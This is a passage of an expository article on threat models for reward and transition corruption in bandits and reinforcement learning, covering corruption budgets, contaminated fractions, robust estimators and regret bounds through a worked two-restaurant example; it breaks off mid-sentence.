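# Threat models for reward and transition corruption in bandits and reinforcement learning

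## What does a corruption model specify?

A corruption model is a set of assumptions about how someone may falsify the feedback that a learning algorithm receives. The algorithm repeatedly chooses an action, observes a reward, and uses what it has observed to choose better later. Web platforms select advertisements this way, and recommender systems select restaurants. A competitor may steer such a system to the wrong choice with fake clicks or fake reviews. Whether an algorithm can withstand this depends on what the competitor can do, so theorems about robustness to corruption start from a corruption model. Most of them concern either multi-armed bandits or Markov decision processes.

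### The multi-armed bandit

The name "bandit" comes from a gambler facing several slot machines ("one-armed bandits") that look alike but pay differently. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) treats the stochastic version as the basic one. In this version, a learner has K actions, or arms, and T rounds. Each arm has a fixed reward distribution that the learner does not know. In each round the learner pulls one arm and sees a reward drawn from that arm's distribution, but not the rewards the other arms would have given. The mean reward μ(a) is the expected reward of arm a, and its gap Δ(a) is the best arm's mean reward minus μ(a).

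Suppose a learner chooses between two arms, A and B, in each of T = 1,000,000 rounds. The arms could be two restaurants that a website recommends, with a reward of 1 if the diner leaves satisfied and 0 otherwise. The reward is 1 with probability 0.6 for arm A and 0.5 for arm B. These probabilities are the arms' true means, so the gap is Δ = 0.1.

Regret measures how much the learner loses by not knowing the best arm from the start. If μ* is the best mean and a_t the arm pulled in round t, then

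R(T) = μ*·T − Σ μ(a_t).

Some authors call this quantity pseudo-regret because it uses mean payouts rather than actual payouts. In the example, each pull of B adds 0.1 to the regret and each pull of A adds nothing. A learner that always pulls B ends with a regret of 100,000, and one that chooses between them with a fair coin toss in every round ends with about 50,000.

Good algorithms do far better, but none can avoid regret, since the learner has to try B to find out that it is worse. Slivkins derives the amount of regret as follows. After n pulls, an arm's average observed reward lies, with high probability, within about √(2 log T / n) of its true mean. The learner therefore needs on the order of log T/Δ² pulls to tell apart two means that differ by Δ. Each pull of the worse arm adds Δ to the regret, so the total is of order log T/Δ. With natural logarithms, the example gives 1,382 pulls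 that each add 0.1, for a regret of about 138.

The figure of 138 is useful for comparing models but is not a forecast of regret, because it leaves out constants, which can be large. Successive Elimination, a standard algorithm, pulls the arms in turn and permanently drops an arm once its confidence interval lies entirely below another arm's. With the constants in Slivkins's proof, it is guaranteed to drop B in the example after at most about 44,000 pulls of B, a regret of 4,400. Lai and Robbins proved a lower bound in 1985 for every algorithm that performs tolerably on all instances. For these two arms, the bound is about 68, if a million rounds is long enough for an asymptotic result to hold.

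As the gap Δ shrinks, log T/Δ grows without limit, but the regret does not, because confusing two nearly equal arms adds little regret. The hardest instances have an intermediate gap of about √(K/T). For two arms and a million rounds, that gap is 0.0014, and a learner that pulled the wrong arm in every round would have a regret of 1,414, which is √(KT). Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi (2012), in *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems*, explain intuitively why no algorithm can improve on this order. Some arm gets at most T/K pulls, which is too few to distinguish a mean of 1/2 from one of 1/2 + √(K/T). Their theorem gives a lower bound of √(KT)/20, or about 71 here. Regret is thus usually of order log T/Δ when the gaps are fixed and of order √(KT) in the worst case over all gaps.

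The adversarial bandit drops the assumption that rewards follow any distribution. They may be arbitrary numbers between 0 and 1, as if an opponent picked them to mislead the learner, and the benchmark is the single arm with the highest total reward over the whole run. Algorithms such as Exp3, which always keep some randomness in their choices, still guarantee regret of order √(KT), up to logarithmic factors. This guarantee is weaker even when nobody tampers with the rewards. In the running example, it is of order 1,414 instead of 138.

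### One round of a corrupted bandit

Many applications fall between these two settings, because most of the feedback is genuine and a small part is corrupted. *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* (Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme, 2018) introduced a model for such cases. Its main example is click fraud. A platform earns money when users click on an advertisement and has to learn which advertisements attract clicks. A bot can repeatedly run searches that trigger a rival's advertisement and never click on it, until the advertisement looks worthless and the platform shows a different one. Fake restaurant reviews work in the same way. The corruption need not be malicious, since building work next door can lower a good restaurant's ratings for a month.

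Each round of their model has four steps.

1. The learner assigns a probability to every arm.
2. The environment draws a true reward for every arm from that arm's distribution.
3. The adversary, who sees these rewards, the learner's probabilities and the history of earlier rounds, may replace any of the rewards with another number between 0 and 1.
4. The learner draws an arm according to its probabilities and observes the corrupted reward of that arm only.

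Suppose the learner chooses arm A or arm B with probability 1/2 each, and in this round A's reward is 1 and B's is 0. The adversary changes A's reward to 0. If the learner chooses A, it sees the false 0 and slightly lowers its estimate of the better arm. If it chooses B, it sees a genuine 0 and the adversary's change has no effect. The learner cannot tell in either case whether the reward it sees is genuine.

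Lykouris and colleagues observed that very little corruption is enough to ruin a standard algorithm, because such algorithms base most of their decisions on a short initial phase. In the example, suppose the adversary makes every early pull of A show 0 and every early pull of B show 1. Successive Elimination, with the margins of error given above, drops A after 111 pulls of each arm. The adversary has to alter only about 122 of those 222 rewards, because 40 percent of A's pulls would have shown 0 anyway and half of B's would have shown 1. The learner then pulls B for the remaining 999,778 rounds and never tries A again, so it cannot discover the mistake. Its regret is almost 100,000, close to the worst possible.

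Exp3 withstands this attack, but it doesn't take advantage of the other 999,878 rewards being uncorrupted. "Best of both worlds" algorithms already existed, which achieve logarithmic regret on purely stochastic rewards and √T-type regret on adversarial ones. Gupta, Koren and Talwar (2019) point out in *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* that such guarantees treat an almost stochastic problem as a fully adversarial one. Seldin and Slivkins had also allowed some contamination in 2014, provided it never reduced the gap by more than half. For the two arms here, the apparent gap would have to stay at 0.05 or more at all times, which rules out the attack just described. Lykouris and colleagues wanted guarantees that hold against such attacks and worsen gradually as corruption grows.

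### When actions have consequences

In a bandit, the learner's choice of arm does not affect the rewards available later. Many tasks lack this property. For example, a doctor's first prescription affects the patient's condition at the next visit, which determines which treatments make sense then. A Markov decision process (MDP) describes such tasks. In the episodic version, the learner acts in episodes of H steps. At each step it sees the current state, chooses an action, receives a reward between 0 and 1, and moves to a new state. The probabilities of moving to each state, called transition probabilities, depend only on the current state and action, and the learner does not know them.

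A policy is a rule that selects an action for each state and step, and its value is its average total reward per episode. Regret is the sum over episodes of the best policy's value minus the value of the policy the learner used. A bandit is the special case with one state and one step.

Lykouris, Simchowitz and colleagues (2019), in *Corruption-robust exploration in episodic reinforcement learning*, extended the corruption model to this setting. Before each episode, the learner commits to a policy, which may be randomized. The adversary sees the policy and the record of earlier episodes, then decides whether to corrupt the coming episode, in which case it may substitute an entirely different MDP. The learner observes only the states it visits and the rewards it receives.

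The adversary can now falsify transitions as well as rewards. One of the paper's examples is a clinical trial in which patients do not follow their prescriptions. Suppose such a trial has two visits and two drugs, and the only reward is a score of 1 for a patient who has recovered by the second visit. If drug X cures 80 percent of patients and drug Y cures 50 percent, prescribing X has a value of 0.8 and prescribing Y has a value of 0.5. If the patients on X secretly stop taking it and only 30 percent recover, the learner will rate X at 0.3 and prefer Y, even though every recorded score is accurate.

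### The choices

A complete corruption model specifies the limit on corruption, the unit for measuring it, what the adversary knows, when the adversary acts, whether the learner knows the limit, and which rewards are used to evaluate the learner.

The amount of corruption can be limited to a total for the whole run or to a share of the rounds. For a fixed number of rounds T, the two limits are equivalent, since 1,000 corrupted rounds in a million are 0.1 percent. They differ as the run gets longer. At ten million rounds, a fixed total still allows 1,000 corrupted rounds, whereas a share of 0.1 percent allows 10,000, so the corrupted fraction can stay the same however long the learner runs.

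The unit of corruption matters once rewards can take values other than 0 and 1. Shifting 1,000 ratings by 0.1 each corrupts 1,000 rounds but changes the rewards by a total of only 100. *Taming the Monster Every Context* (2026), which studies bandits where the learner sees some information about each user before choosing, counts corrupted rounds. In MDPs, Lykouris and Simchowitz's model counts each corrupted episode in full, however slight the change. *Improved Corruption Robust Algorithms for Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Du and Jamieson, 2021) replaced that count with the size of the changes to rewards and transitions, so its bounds distinguish small changes from large ones. A model that adds up sizes must also specify whether the total includes the changes the adversary prepared for all arms or only the change to the arm the learner pulled.

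That last question is related to what the adversary knows. In the four-step round, the adversary knows the learner's probabilities but not which action will be drawn. *Mixing Makes Markovian Contexts Cheap for Linear Bandits* (2026) uses a similar adversary, which may know the learner's policy and the past but not the current action, and measures each round's corruption by the largest change over all available actions. A stronger adversary sees the action before choosing the corruption, so the learner can no longer protect itself by randomizing.

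The timing of corruption can matter more than the amount. The 122 alterations defeated Successive Elimination because they came first. If the adversary had spread them evenly over the million rounds, about 11 would have fallen within the first 88,000, the most the algorithm needs to compare the two arms. By the end of that comparison, they would have changed the difference between the averages by less than 0.0003, while the true gap is 0.1. Most models therefore let the adversary concentrate its corruption in any rounds it chooses. They differ in whether it can change the schedule during the run. *Taming the Monster Every Context* makes the adversary specify the corrupted rounds at the start.

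A learner that knows the limit can allow for it, for instance by requiring more evidence before it drops an arm. But a website seldom knows how many of its reviewers are fake. *Online Learning to Rank under Corruption* (2025), which studies algorithms that order a list of items and learn from clicks, therefore assumes that the learner does not know the limit. According to *A Jointly Efficient and Near-Optimal Algorithm for Heteroskedastic Generalized Linear Bandits* (2026), existing techniques can remove the need to know the limit in some models where the adversary commits before the learner draws its action. The paper adds that when the adversary sees the action first, no algorithm can in general match the rate achievable with a known limit for every possible amount of corruption.

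Finally, a corruption model must specify which rewards count toward regret. Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme defined regret by the corrupted rewards, while Gupta and colleagues used almost the same protocol in each round but defined regret by the true means. For a restaurant guide, the true means seem the natural choice, because fake reviews don't change how good the food is.

*Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* (2026) specifies all of these points explicitly. It studies linear bandits, where each arm has a known list of d features and its mean reward is a weighted sum of them. The weights are unknown, and an opponent may change them from round to round. The adversary sees the learner's action and then shifts the observed reward by at most 1 per round and at most C in total. The learner knows C, and regret is measured with the clean rewards.

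The paper gives two reasons why such a model adds something to the adversarial bandit, which already permits arbitrary rewards. First, the corruption depends on the action just taken, so no weights chosen before the action can reproduce it. Second, an adversarial bandit algorithm tries to do well on the rewards it observes, but in this model the observed rewards are not the ones used to measure performance.

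## What can a learner achieve when total corruption is bounded?

The simplest way to limit an adversary is to set a total for the whole run. Lykouris and colleagues measure the corruption of a round by the largest change the adversary makes to any arm's reward, and add up these amounts:

C∞ = Σ_t max_a |r̃_t(a) − r_t(a)|

Here r_t(a) is the true reward of arm a in round t and r̃_t(a) is the corrupted reward. In the running example, every true reward is 0 or 1. If the corrupted rewards are also 0 or 1, C∞ is the number of rounds in which the adversary changes at least one arm's reward. A round counts once even if the adversary changes both A's reward from 1 to 0 and B's from 0 to 1. A round in which it changes only A's reward also counts once, even if the learner pulls B and never sees the change.

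A corruption budget of 1,000 means that C∞ is at most 1,000. Lykouris and colleagues require this bound to hold in every run, however the random rewards turn out. Gupta and colleagues let C∞ vary from run to run and state their guarantee in terms of the amount of corruption the adversary actually used. In this section, C∞ stands for the full budget, which the learner knows. Some algorithms work without knowing the budget, but how much this weakens their guarantees depends on the adversary.

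The adversary chooses when to use its budget. With 1,000 units, it could shift every reward in the run by 0.001, which would be harmless here because the two arms differ by 0.1. But a guarantee that depends only on C∞ has to hold for every schedule, including one that uses the whole budget at the start.

### Why plain elimination fails

The earlier attack on Successive Elimination falsified the rewards of both arms. An adversary that can corrupt only the better arm's rewards needs a somewhat larger budget. Suppose it can turn good reviews of restaurant A into bad ones but can't change B's reviews. Every observed reward from A is then 0, while B's average stays near 0.5. The algorithm drops an arm when its average is more than two margins of error below another's, so with a difference of 0.5 it drops A after 443 pulls of each arm. About 266 of A's 443 rewards would have been 1 without the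 attack, so the attack uses about 266 units of the budget.

As in the earlier attack, the regret ends just below 100,000, or about 376 per unit of corruption. This ratio increases in a longer run. The corruption the attack needs is proportional to log T, so at ten million rounds the adversary needs about 310 units, while the regret rises to almost a million.

The algorithm fails because its margin of error allows only for chance. After 443 pulls, the margin is 0.25, and chance alone very rarely moves an average that far, but the false zeros move A's average by 0.6. The fixed order of pulls also helps the adversary, as Lykouris and colleagues point out for deterministic algorithms in general. Since the learner alternates between A and B, the adversary always knows which arm comes next and wastes no corruption on the arm that won't be pulled.

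### Widening the confidence intervals

If the adversary can change the rewards by at most C∞ in total, it can change the sum of any n observed rewards by at most C∞, and their average by at most C∞/n. Lykouris and colleagues therefore add this amount to the margin of error:

margin(n) = √(2 log T / n) + C∞/n

The first term covers chance and the second covers corruption. The formula uses the constant from the earlier calculations, which differs slightly from theirs. The same two terms appear in later work on more complicated problems. For example, *Communication-Corruption Coupling and Verification in Cooperative Multi-Objective Bandits* (Shi, 2026) uses them for several learners that share data and receive a list of scores instead of a single reward.

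With a budget of 1,000, the wider margin makes the early attack impossible. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the two averages cannot differ by more than 1, and the two margins add up to more than 1 until the learner has pulled each arm about 2,529 times. Before then, it cannot drop either arm. After that, it drops A only if chance produces an unusually large error, because the margin already allows for the adversary's full budget.

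The drawback is that the learner also keeps B longer. With high probability, A's observed average is at most one margin below its true mean, and B's is at most one margin above. The observed difference is then at least Δ minus two margins. The learner drops B when this difference exceeds two margins, which must happen once the margin is below Δ/4.

Without corruption, this takes 32 log T/Δ² pulls of B, or about 44,000 in the example. Solving the inequality for n shows that the term C∞/n delays it by at most 8C∞/Δ pulls. Each of these pulls adds Δ to the regret, so the extra regret is at most 8C∞. With a smaller gap, the learner needs more pulls to rule out corruption, but each pull adds proportionally less regret.

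The following table shows the guarantees for a budget of 1,000 when B's mean is 0.5 and A's mean is 0.6, 0.7 or 0.9.

| Gap Δ | Most pulls of B, ordinary margin, no corruption | Most pulls of B, wider margin | Extra regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 44,210 | 109,613 | 6,540 |
| 0.2 | 11,052 | 41,388 | 6,067 |
| 0.4 | 2,763 | 16,817 | 5,621 |

The number of extra pulls falls by almost four fifths from the first row to the last, but the extra regret hardly changes. Total regret in the running example is at most about 10,960, while plain elimination can incur nine times that much against an adversary with a quarter of the budget.

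The original analysis, by Lykouris and colleagues, did not show this cancellation. They proved that the algorithm eliminates a bad arm after a number of pulls that includes 6C∞/Δ² due to corruption, which adds regret of order C∞/Δ. For the two arms here, that is 600,000 pulls and 60,000 regret. Their proof only needs C∞/n to be at most Δ/6, which 6C∞/Δ pulls achieve, so the second factor of 1/Δ was unnecessary. They noted later in the paper that the gap could be removed from this regret term. Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2024) worked out the sharper version in *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks*. In their proof, corruption accounts for 8C∞/Δ pulls, or 80,000 here, which adds 8,000 regret.

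With more than two arms, the extra regret is of order C∞ for each bad arm, or KC∞ in total. The learner doesn't know which arm the adversary will target, so it must allow for the whole budget in every arm's interval. If the adversary cannot see the action in advance, choosing arms at random can remove the factor K. Gupta and colleagues showed this for a known budget, and *A Near-optimal, Scalable and Parallelizable Framework for Stochastic Bandits* (2025) showed it for an unknown one.

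### Why regret of order C∞ is unavoidable

No algorithm can make the corruption term much smaller than C∞. The proof uses two versions of the example. In the first, A has a mean of 0.6 and B has a mean of 0.5. In the second, the means are swapped. The learner is told that it faces one of these two versions, but not which one.

In either version, the adversary makes the better arm look like the worse one. Whenever the better arm's reward is 1, the adversary changes it to 0 with probability 1/6. The better arm then shows 1 with probability 0.5, like the other arm. The corruption averages 0.6 × 1/6 = 0.1 per round, which is the gap Δ. A budget of C∞ therefore lasts about C∞/Δ rounds, or 10,000 rounds for a budget of 1,000.

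During these rounds, the learner sees fair coin tosses from both arms in both versions, so the expected number of pulls of each arm is the same in the two versions. Each pull of B adds 0.1 to the regret in the first version, and each pull of A adds 0.1 in the second. The expected regrets of the two versions therefore sum to 0.1 × 10,000 = 1,000, and at least one of them is 500 or more. In general, the larger one is at least C∞/2. Later rounds cannot reduce this regret, because regret measured with true means never decreases.

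In this argument, the adversary's changes depend on random rewards, so 10,000 rounds use 1,000 units of corruption only on average, and some runs exceed the budget. If the budget must hold in every run, the adversary can plan for 9,000 rounds and stop early if its budget runs out, which happens in fewer than one run in a thousand. The larger regret is then still about 450.

The argument holds even if the adversary does not react to the learner and the learner knows the budget, the gap and the adversary's method. Lykouris and colleagues give the simplest case, in which Δ = 1 and the adversary makes the two arms look identical for the first C∞ rounds. The learner can only guess, so its regret is C∞/2.

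Gupta and colleagues prove the same kind of bound by swapping the arms' rewards. Before corruption, one arm always gives a reward of 1 and the other always gives 0. In each round, the adversary swaps the two rewards with probability 1/2, so the learner can't tell which arm is better. A swap changes both rewards by 1 but adds only 1 to the total corruption, because C∞ counts only the largest change in each round. The adversary therefore uses 1/2 unit of corruption per round on average and can continue for about 2C∞ rounds. The learner has to guess and loses an average of 1/2 per round, so its regret is about C∞, twice the mirror-image bound.

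Swapping also takes less corruption per round in the running example. In 30 percent of rounds, A's true reward is 1 and B's is 0, and in 20 percent it is the reverse. If the adversary swaps the rewards in one sixth of the rounds in which A would have looked better, each arm looks better in exactly 25 percent of rounds. This alters only 5 percent of all rounds, so 1,000 units last 20,000 rounds instead of 10,000, and the larger of the two regrets is at least 1,000.

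For two arms, these lower bounds match the upper bound for widened intervals up to constant factors. The bounds still differ by a factor of about 11 in the example, where the lower bound is about 1,000 and the upper bound is about 10,960. *Efficient and Optimal Policy Gradient Algorithm for Corrupted Multi-armed Bandits* (2025) reports the same match up to constant factors for the SAMBA algorithm, whose regret is of order log T + C∞.

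The lower bound also shows when robustness is impossible. With a budget of 50,000, the adversary can keep swapping for the entire million rounds. The learner never finds out which restaurant is better and loses at least 50,000 in one of the two versions, which is no better than choosing by coin toss. Only feedback that the adversary cannot corrupt would help. Shi studies this case by letting the learner verify a limited number of observations. About K log T/Δ² verified observations are enough to identify the best arm, up to constant factors. For the two restaurants, this is roughly 2,800 diners whose opinions the website checks itself.

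### Additive and multiplicative bounds

The widened intervals have an additive regret bound, in which corruption adds a term to the ordinary regret. Other algorithms have multiplicative bounds, which multiply the ordinary regret by the budget. If the ordinary regret is 138, as in the example without constants, a budget of 10 gives 148 under an additive bound and 1,380 under a multiplicative one. With a budget of 1,000, the bounds are 1,138 and 138,000. The bound of 138,000 is uninformative, because even a learner that always pulls B loses only 100,000.

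Widening the intervals to allow for corruption reduces the learner's reward even when no corruption occurs, and this drawback led to multiplicative bounds. If all feedback is genuine and the averages are close to the true means, the learner takes about 41,000 pulls to rule out B instead of 11,000. A website that allows for 1,000 fake reviews and receives none would have about 3,000 fewer satisfied diners.

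Lykouris and colleagues avoided this problem by running two copies of the elimination algorithm, one fast and one slow. In each round, the learner uses the slow copy with probability 1/C∞ and the fast copy otherwise. The adversary must choose its corruption before knowing which copy the learner will use, so the slow copy receives only about one unit of corruption on average, and a slightly wider margin protects it. When the slow copy drops an arm, the fast copy drops it too. Without corruption, both copies find the better arm quickly and the regret stays of order log T/Δ.

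Corruption may cause the fast copy to drop A and keep pulling B until the slow copy corrects it. That correction takes on the order of log T/Δ² pulls of B by the slow copy, which acts in only one of every C∞ rounds. The learner may therefore pull B about C∞ log T/Δ² times, which gives regret of order C∞ log T/Δ. (The proven bound also has a factor of K and another logarithm.) In the example, the slow copy would need 1,382 pulls of B, but with a budget of 1,000 it acts in only about 1,000 of the million rounds, so the rounds run out first.

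Such an algorithm makes sense if corruption is unlikely and the possible amount is small. With a budget of 10, ignoring constants, the regret is 138 if no corruption occurs and 1,380 if it does. When substantial corruption is likely, an additive bound is far better. Gupta and colleagues later obtained an additive bound in terms of the corruption that actually occurs, so a learner no longer has to accept a multiplicative bound to keep an unused budget from increasing its regret.

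Wang and colleagues show that one algorithm can have either kind of bound, depending on when it stops eliminating arms. They wanted a guarantee that holds for all gaps, including gaps too small to detect. The learner eliminates arms using widened intervals until the remaining arms are within some tolerance ε of the best. It then pulls these arms in turn for the rest of the run, which adds at most about εT to the regret.

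- If it stops after log T/ε² + C∞/ε pulls of each arm, the total regret is of order K log T/ε + εT + KC∞. The best choice of ε makes this √(KT log T) + KC∞, an additive bound.
- If it stops after (log T + C∞)/ε² pulls, the regret is of order K(log T + C∞)/ε + εT. The best ε now depends on the budget, and the result is √(KT(log T + C∞)), a multiplicative bound.

For two arms, a million rounds and a budget of 1,000, the additive bound is about 7,300 and the multiplicative one about 45,000, ignoring constants. The multiplicative bound grows only with the square root of C∞, but it becomes the smaller of the two only when the budget exceeds about T/K, or 500,000, and by then neither bound guarantees anything. Wang and colleagues still use the multiplicative version as a component of algorithms for an unknown budget, where its slower growth helps. When the budget is known, they expect elimination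 without an early stop to work better in practice, because a learner that stops early may keep pulling slightly inferior arms that it could have ruled out.

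## What changes when a fraction of the feedback is corrupted?

A limit on the corrupted share of feedback describes much bad feedback better than a limit on the total. Under a fixed budget, the corrupted share shrinks as a run gets longer, but if one in twenty restaurant reviewers rates without thinking, the millionth review is as likely to be careless as the first. *What You See May Not Be What You Get* (Niss and Tewari, 2019) studies bandit algorithms for education, where students or paid online workers rate teaching material. It cites estimates that 2 to 30 percent of Mechanical Turk workers give low-quality answers, and that the most common share of careless responses in surveys is 8 to 12 percent.

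### Random contamination and limits on every prefix

The standard model of a corrupted share comes from the statistician Peter Huber, who proposed it in 1964. Basu, Maillard and Mathieu (2022), in *Bandits Corrupted by Nature*, apply it to bandits. After the learner pulls arm a, a biased coin decides what it sees. With probability 1 − ε, it sees a genuine reward from the arm's true distribution P_a. With probability ε, it sees a draw from some other distribution H_a. The observed rewards therefore follow the mixture

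(1 − ε)P_a + εH_a.

The corrupted fraction ε must be below 1/2, but the corrupting distribution H_a can be arbitrary. The coin flip that decides whether a reward is corrupted does not depend on the learner's earlier choices or the genuine reward. Regret is defined using the means of the genuine rewards, partly because the mixture of genuine and corrupted rewards may not have a mean.

Basu and colleagues motivate their model with a beekeeper who chooses among treatments for varroa mites and counts the dead mites by hand. If the weekly count followed a Poisson distribution with a mean of 100, its standard deviation would be 10, but published data include a count above 200. The errors have no obvious upper limit, even though nobody is attacking the beekeeper. *CRIMED* (Agrawal, Mathieu and colleagues, 2023) uses the same model but lets the corruption distribution H_a change from round to round.

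*Corruption-Tolerant Bandit Learning* (Kapoor, Patel and Kar, 2019) also uses independent coin tosses to decide which rounds are corrupted in ordinary bandits. For contextual bandits, where the learner sees some information before each choice, an adversary picks the corrupted rounds, but at any time t, at most a fraction ε of the first t rounds may be corrupted. With ε = 1 percent, the adversary cannot corrupt any of the first 99 rounds and can corrupt at most 100 of the first 10,000. Niss and Tewari apply a similar limit to each arm, so at any time at most a fraction ε of the rewards seen from that arm may be corrupted.

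The prefix limit rules out the early attack on Successive Elimination. That attack falsified about 266 of arm A's first 443 rewards, or 60 percent, whereas a 1 percent limit allows four. Random contamination makes such an attack extremely unlikely, although the share of false rewards can exceed its average for a while. For example, the first reward has a 1 percent chance of being false, in which case the share starts at 100 percent.

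### The two restaurants

Suppose that false reviews, like genuine ones, can only be 0 or 1. The most harmful contamination makes every false review of A a 0 and every false review of B a 1. Restaurant A then shows a 1 with probability 0.6(1 − ε), and B with probability 0.5(1 − ε) + ε, which is 0.5 + 0.5ε. The two are equal when

0.6(1 − ε) = 0.5 + 0.5ε,

which gives ε = 1/11, or about 9.1 percent. The following table shows what happens at smaller shares.

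| Share ε | A shows 1 | B shows 1 | Apparent gap | Regret, ignoring constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.600 | 0.500 | 0.100 | 138 |
| 1% | 0.594 | 0.505 | 0.089 | 174 |
| 5% | 0.570 | 0.525 | 0.045 | 682 |
| 9% | 0.546 | 0.545 | 0.001 | run too short to tell |
| 1/11 | 0.545 | 0.545 | 0 | arms identical |

The last column uses the earlier estimate of log T/Δ² pulls with the apparent gap in place of Δ, but each pull of B still adds the true gap of 0.1 to the regret. At 1 percent, this gives 1,744 pulls and a regret of 174. The learner doesn't need a special algorithm, because the contamination is the same in every round and the feedback therefore comes from an ordinary stochastic bandit with means of 0.594 and 0.505. A is still the better arm, so regret remains logarithmic. At 9 percent, the same calculation gives almost 14 million pulls, more than the one million rounds in the run.

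When the corrupted fraction is 1/11, no amount of data helps the learner identify the better restaurant. If B were the better one, the corresponding contamination would also make both restaurants show a 1 with probability 6/11. The learner sees the same feedback in both cases, so it loses at least 50,000 in one of them.

Any two reward distributions have a similar threshold, which depends on their total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. Contamination can make the distributions identical once ε/(1 − ε) reaches this distance. For the restaurants the distance is 0.1, so the threshold is ε = 1/11.

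The learner also has to know an upper limit on ε. Agrawal and colleagues prove that without one, no one can construct a confidence interval for an arm's true mean. Suppose 59.4 percent of A's reviews on a website are good, and 50.5 percent of B's. If at most 1 percent of the reviews are false, A must be better. If 9 percent could be false, B might be slightly better, because B's false reviews could all be bad and A's all good. More reviews would then make the two percentages more precise but would not show whether A or B is better.

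### Outliers of any size

Models that limit the fraction of corrupted feedback restrict only how often corruption occurs, so their theorems, unlike those for a corruption budget, can allow changes of any size. This matters when the learner doesn't know the range of genuine rewards. A website that expects a 0 or a 1 can reject a review of 50, but the beekeeper can't be sure that a count of 900 is a mistake.

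If a fraction ε of the observations is off by M, the sample mean shifts by εM, so unbounded outliers can shift it by any amount. In one of Basu and colleagues' simulations, the two best arms have true means of 1 and 0.95. The outliers average −1,000 for the better arm and 100 for the other. If 3 percent of observations are outliers, the sample means settle near −29 and 3.9, which reverses the ranking, and more data makes the learner more certain of the wrong order.

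The median is much harder to move. Take genuine rewards that follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and let 1 percent of all observations be extremely low outliers. Half of all observations lie below the median, and one fiftieth of that half consists of outliers. The median therefore falls at about the 49.5th percentile of the genuine rewards instead of the 50th, which is 0.013σ too low. It makes no difference whether the outliers are −10σ or −1,000,000σ. But the error is the same with ten thousand observations as with ten million. Statisticians call an error that remains with unlimited data a bias. For a normal distribution, the median's largest bias is

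σΦ⁻¹(1/(2(1 − ε))),

where Φ⁻¹(q) is the point below which a standard normal variable falls with probability q. Agrawal and colleagues chose the median because no other estimator of a normal distribution's centre has a smaller worst-case bias. They also prove that the chance of missing the true mean by noticeably more than the bias falls exponentially with the number of observations, for any ε below 1/2.

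However, the median doesn't suit the two restaurants. If genuine rewards are 0 or 1, the median only shows which value is more common, so restaurants that satisfy 60 and 90 percent of their diners both have a median of 1.

A trimmed mean discards the smallest and largest fraction α of the observations and averages the rest. If α is at least ε, an outlier that survives the trimming must lie within the range of the genuine rewards, so it can do only limited harm. Niss and Tewari prove that with high probability, after n observations of an arm by time t, the error is at most

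σ/(1 − 2α) · (√(4 log t / n) + 4α√(6 log t)).

Here σ measures the spread of the genuine rewards, whose tails must be no heavier than a normal distribution's. Only the first term shrinks as n grows. A similar bound holds for the shorth mean, which averages the observations in the shortest interval containing a fraction 1 − α of them. The shorth mean takes longer to compute but may work better when the outliers are moderate in size and mostly on one side.

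The sample mean is the number θ for which the deviations X_i − θ add up to zero. Huber's estimator uses the same condition but first caps each deviation at β in either direction, so an outlier counts no more than an observation at distance β. The estimate equals the sample mean when β is very large and is close to the median when β is very small. Basu and colleagues bound the bias from contamination by 2βε/(p − ε) once n is large, where p is the probability that a genuine reward lies within β/2 of its mean. For normal rewards with β = 4σ and ε = 1 percent, the bound is 0.085σ.

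A small β would reduce that bias but create another if the genuine rewards are skewed, as mite counts probably are. Cutting off a long upper tail pulls the estimate below the true mean even when all the data are genuine. If only the variance is known, this second bias can be as large as 2σ²/β. If we ignore the denominator p − ε, the two biases are equal at β = σ/√ε and total 4σ√ε, or 0.4σ at 1 percent contamination. Earlier work on heavy-tailed rewards without corruption let β grow with the square root of the number of observations. Basu and colleagues point out that this causes linear regret when rewards are corrupted, because outliers have a growing effect on the estimate.

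Huge outliers are a poor attack on a learner that uses a robust estimator. Agrawal and colleagues derived the contamination that makes two arms hardest to tell apart, and it places false rewards only where genuine ones can occur. For two arms with normally distributed rewards, it adds observations to the upper tail of the worse arm and the lower tail of the better one. The false reviews in the restaurant example similarly look like ordinary good or bad reviews.

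### Regret guarantees and the gaps they require

If each arm's estimate can be off by some amount in either direction, the learner cannot tell which of two arms is better when their estimates differ by less than twice that amount. Robust bandit algorithms therefore come with a condition relating ε to the gap.

The algorithm of Niss and Tewari, crUCB, pulls the arm with the highest sum of a robust estimate and a margin for chance. With the trimmed mean, its regret is at most 8σ√(KT log T) plus 15 times the sum of the gaps, provided that

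ε ≤ α ≤ Δ/(4(Δ + 4σ√(6 log T))),

where Δ is the smallest gap. For a fixed gap, the regret is even logarithmic, because their proof limits the pulls of each worse arm to 64σ² log T/Δ² + 15. But the condition is demanding. In the version for rewards with a known bound of 1, it allows ε up to 0.6 percent for the two restaurants, although random contamination needs 9.1 percent to make them identical. Part of the difference comes from the adversary, which in their model sees the action and chooses which rewards to falsify.

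When ε is too large for some of the gaps, Niss and Tewari's bound gains a term linear in T and becomes √(KT) + αT/(1 − 4α), up to logarithms and the factor σ, for any α below 1/4. The learner may keep pulling an arm whose gap is too small to detect, but each pull adds little regret because the gap is small. Niss and Tewari add that no algorithm can avoid linear regret once ε exceeds the smallest gap, since the adversary can turn enough of the worse arm's bad rewards into good ones. With the constants in their proof, the linear term is of little use in the running example, because at α = 1 percent and σ = 1/2 it allows a loss of up to 0.76 per round, while always choosing B loses only 0.1.

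In their simulations, crUCB did better than this suggests. They ran five arms for 1,000 rounds and falsified 5 or 10 percent of the rewards at random. The regret of crUCB rose only slightly, while that of Tsallis-INF, a "best of both worlds" algorithm, increased with the contamination. When they put all the corruption at the start, which violates the prefix limit, every algorithm they tested did badly. They left out the algorithm of Gupta and colleagues, the only one they knew of that allows for such an attack. That algorithm works in phases, and its first phase would have lasted more than 1,000 rounds, so it would have chosen arms at random throughout.

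Basu and colleagues ask how much regret is unavoidable. They contaminate pairs of arms with rewards of 0 or 1 and find that the answer depends on how the gap compares with the standard deviation σ. If Δ ≤ 2σε/√(1 − 2ε), contamination can make the arms identical and logarithmic regret is impossible. For arms that pay with probabilities 0.55 and 0.45, this condition gives the threshold of 1/11 again. Between that threshold and 2σ, the learner needs on the order of σ² log T/Δ̄² pulls of the worse arm, where

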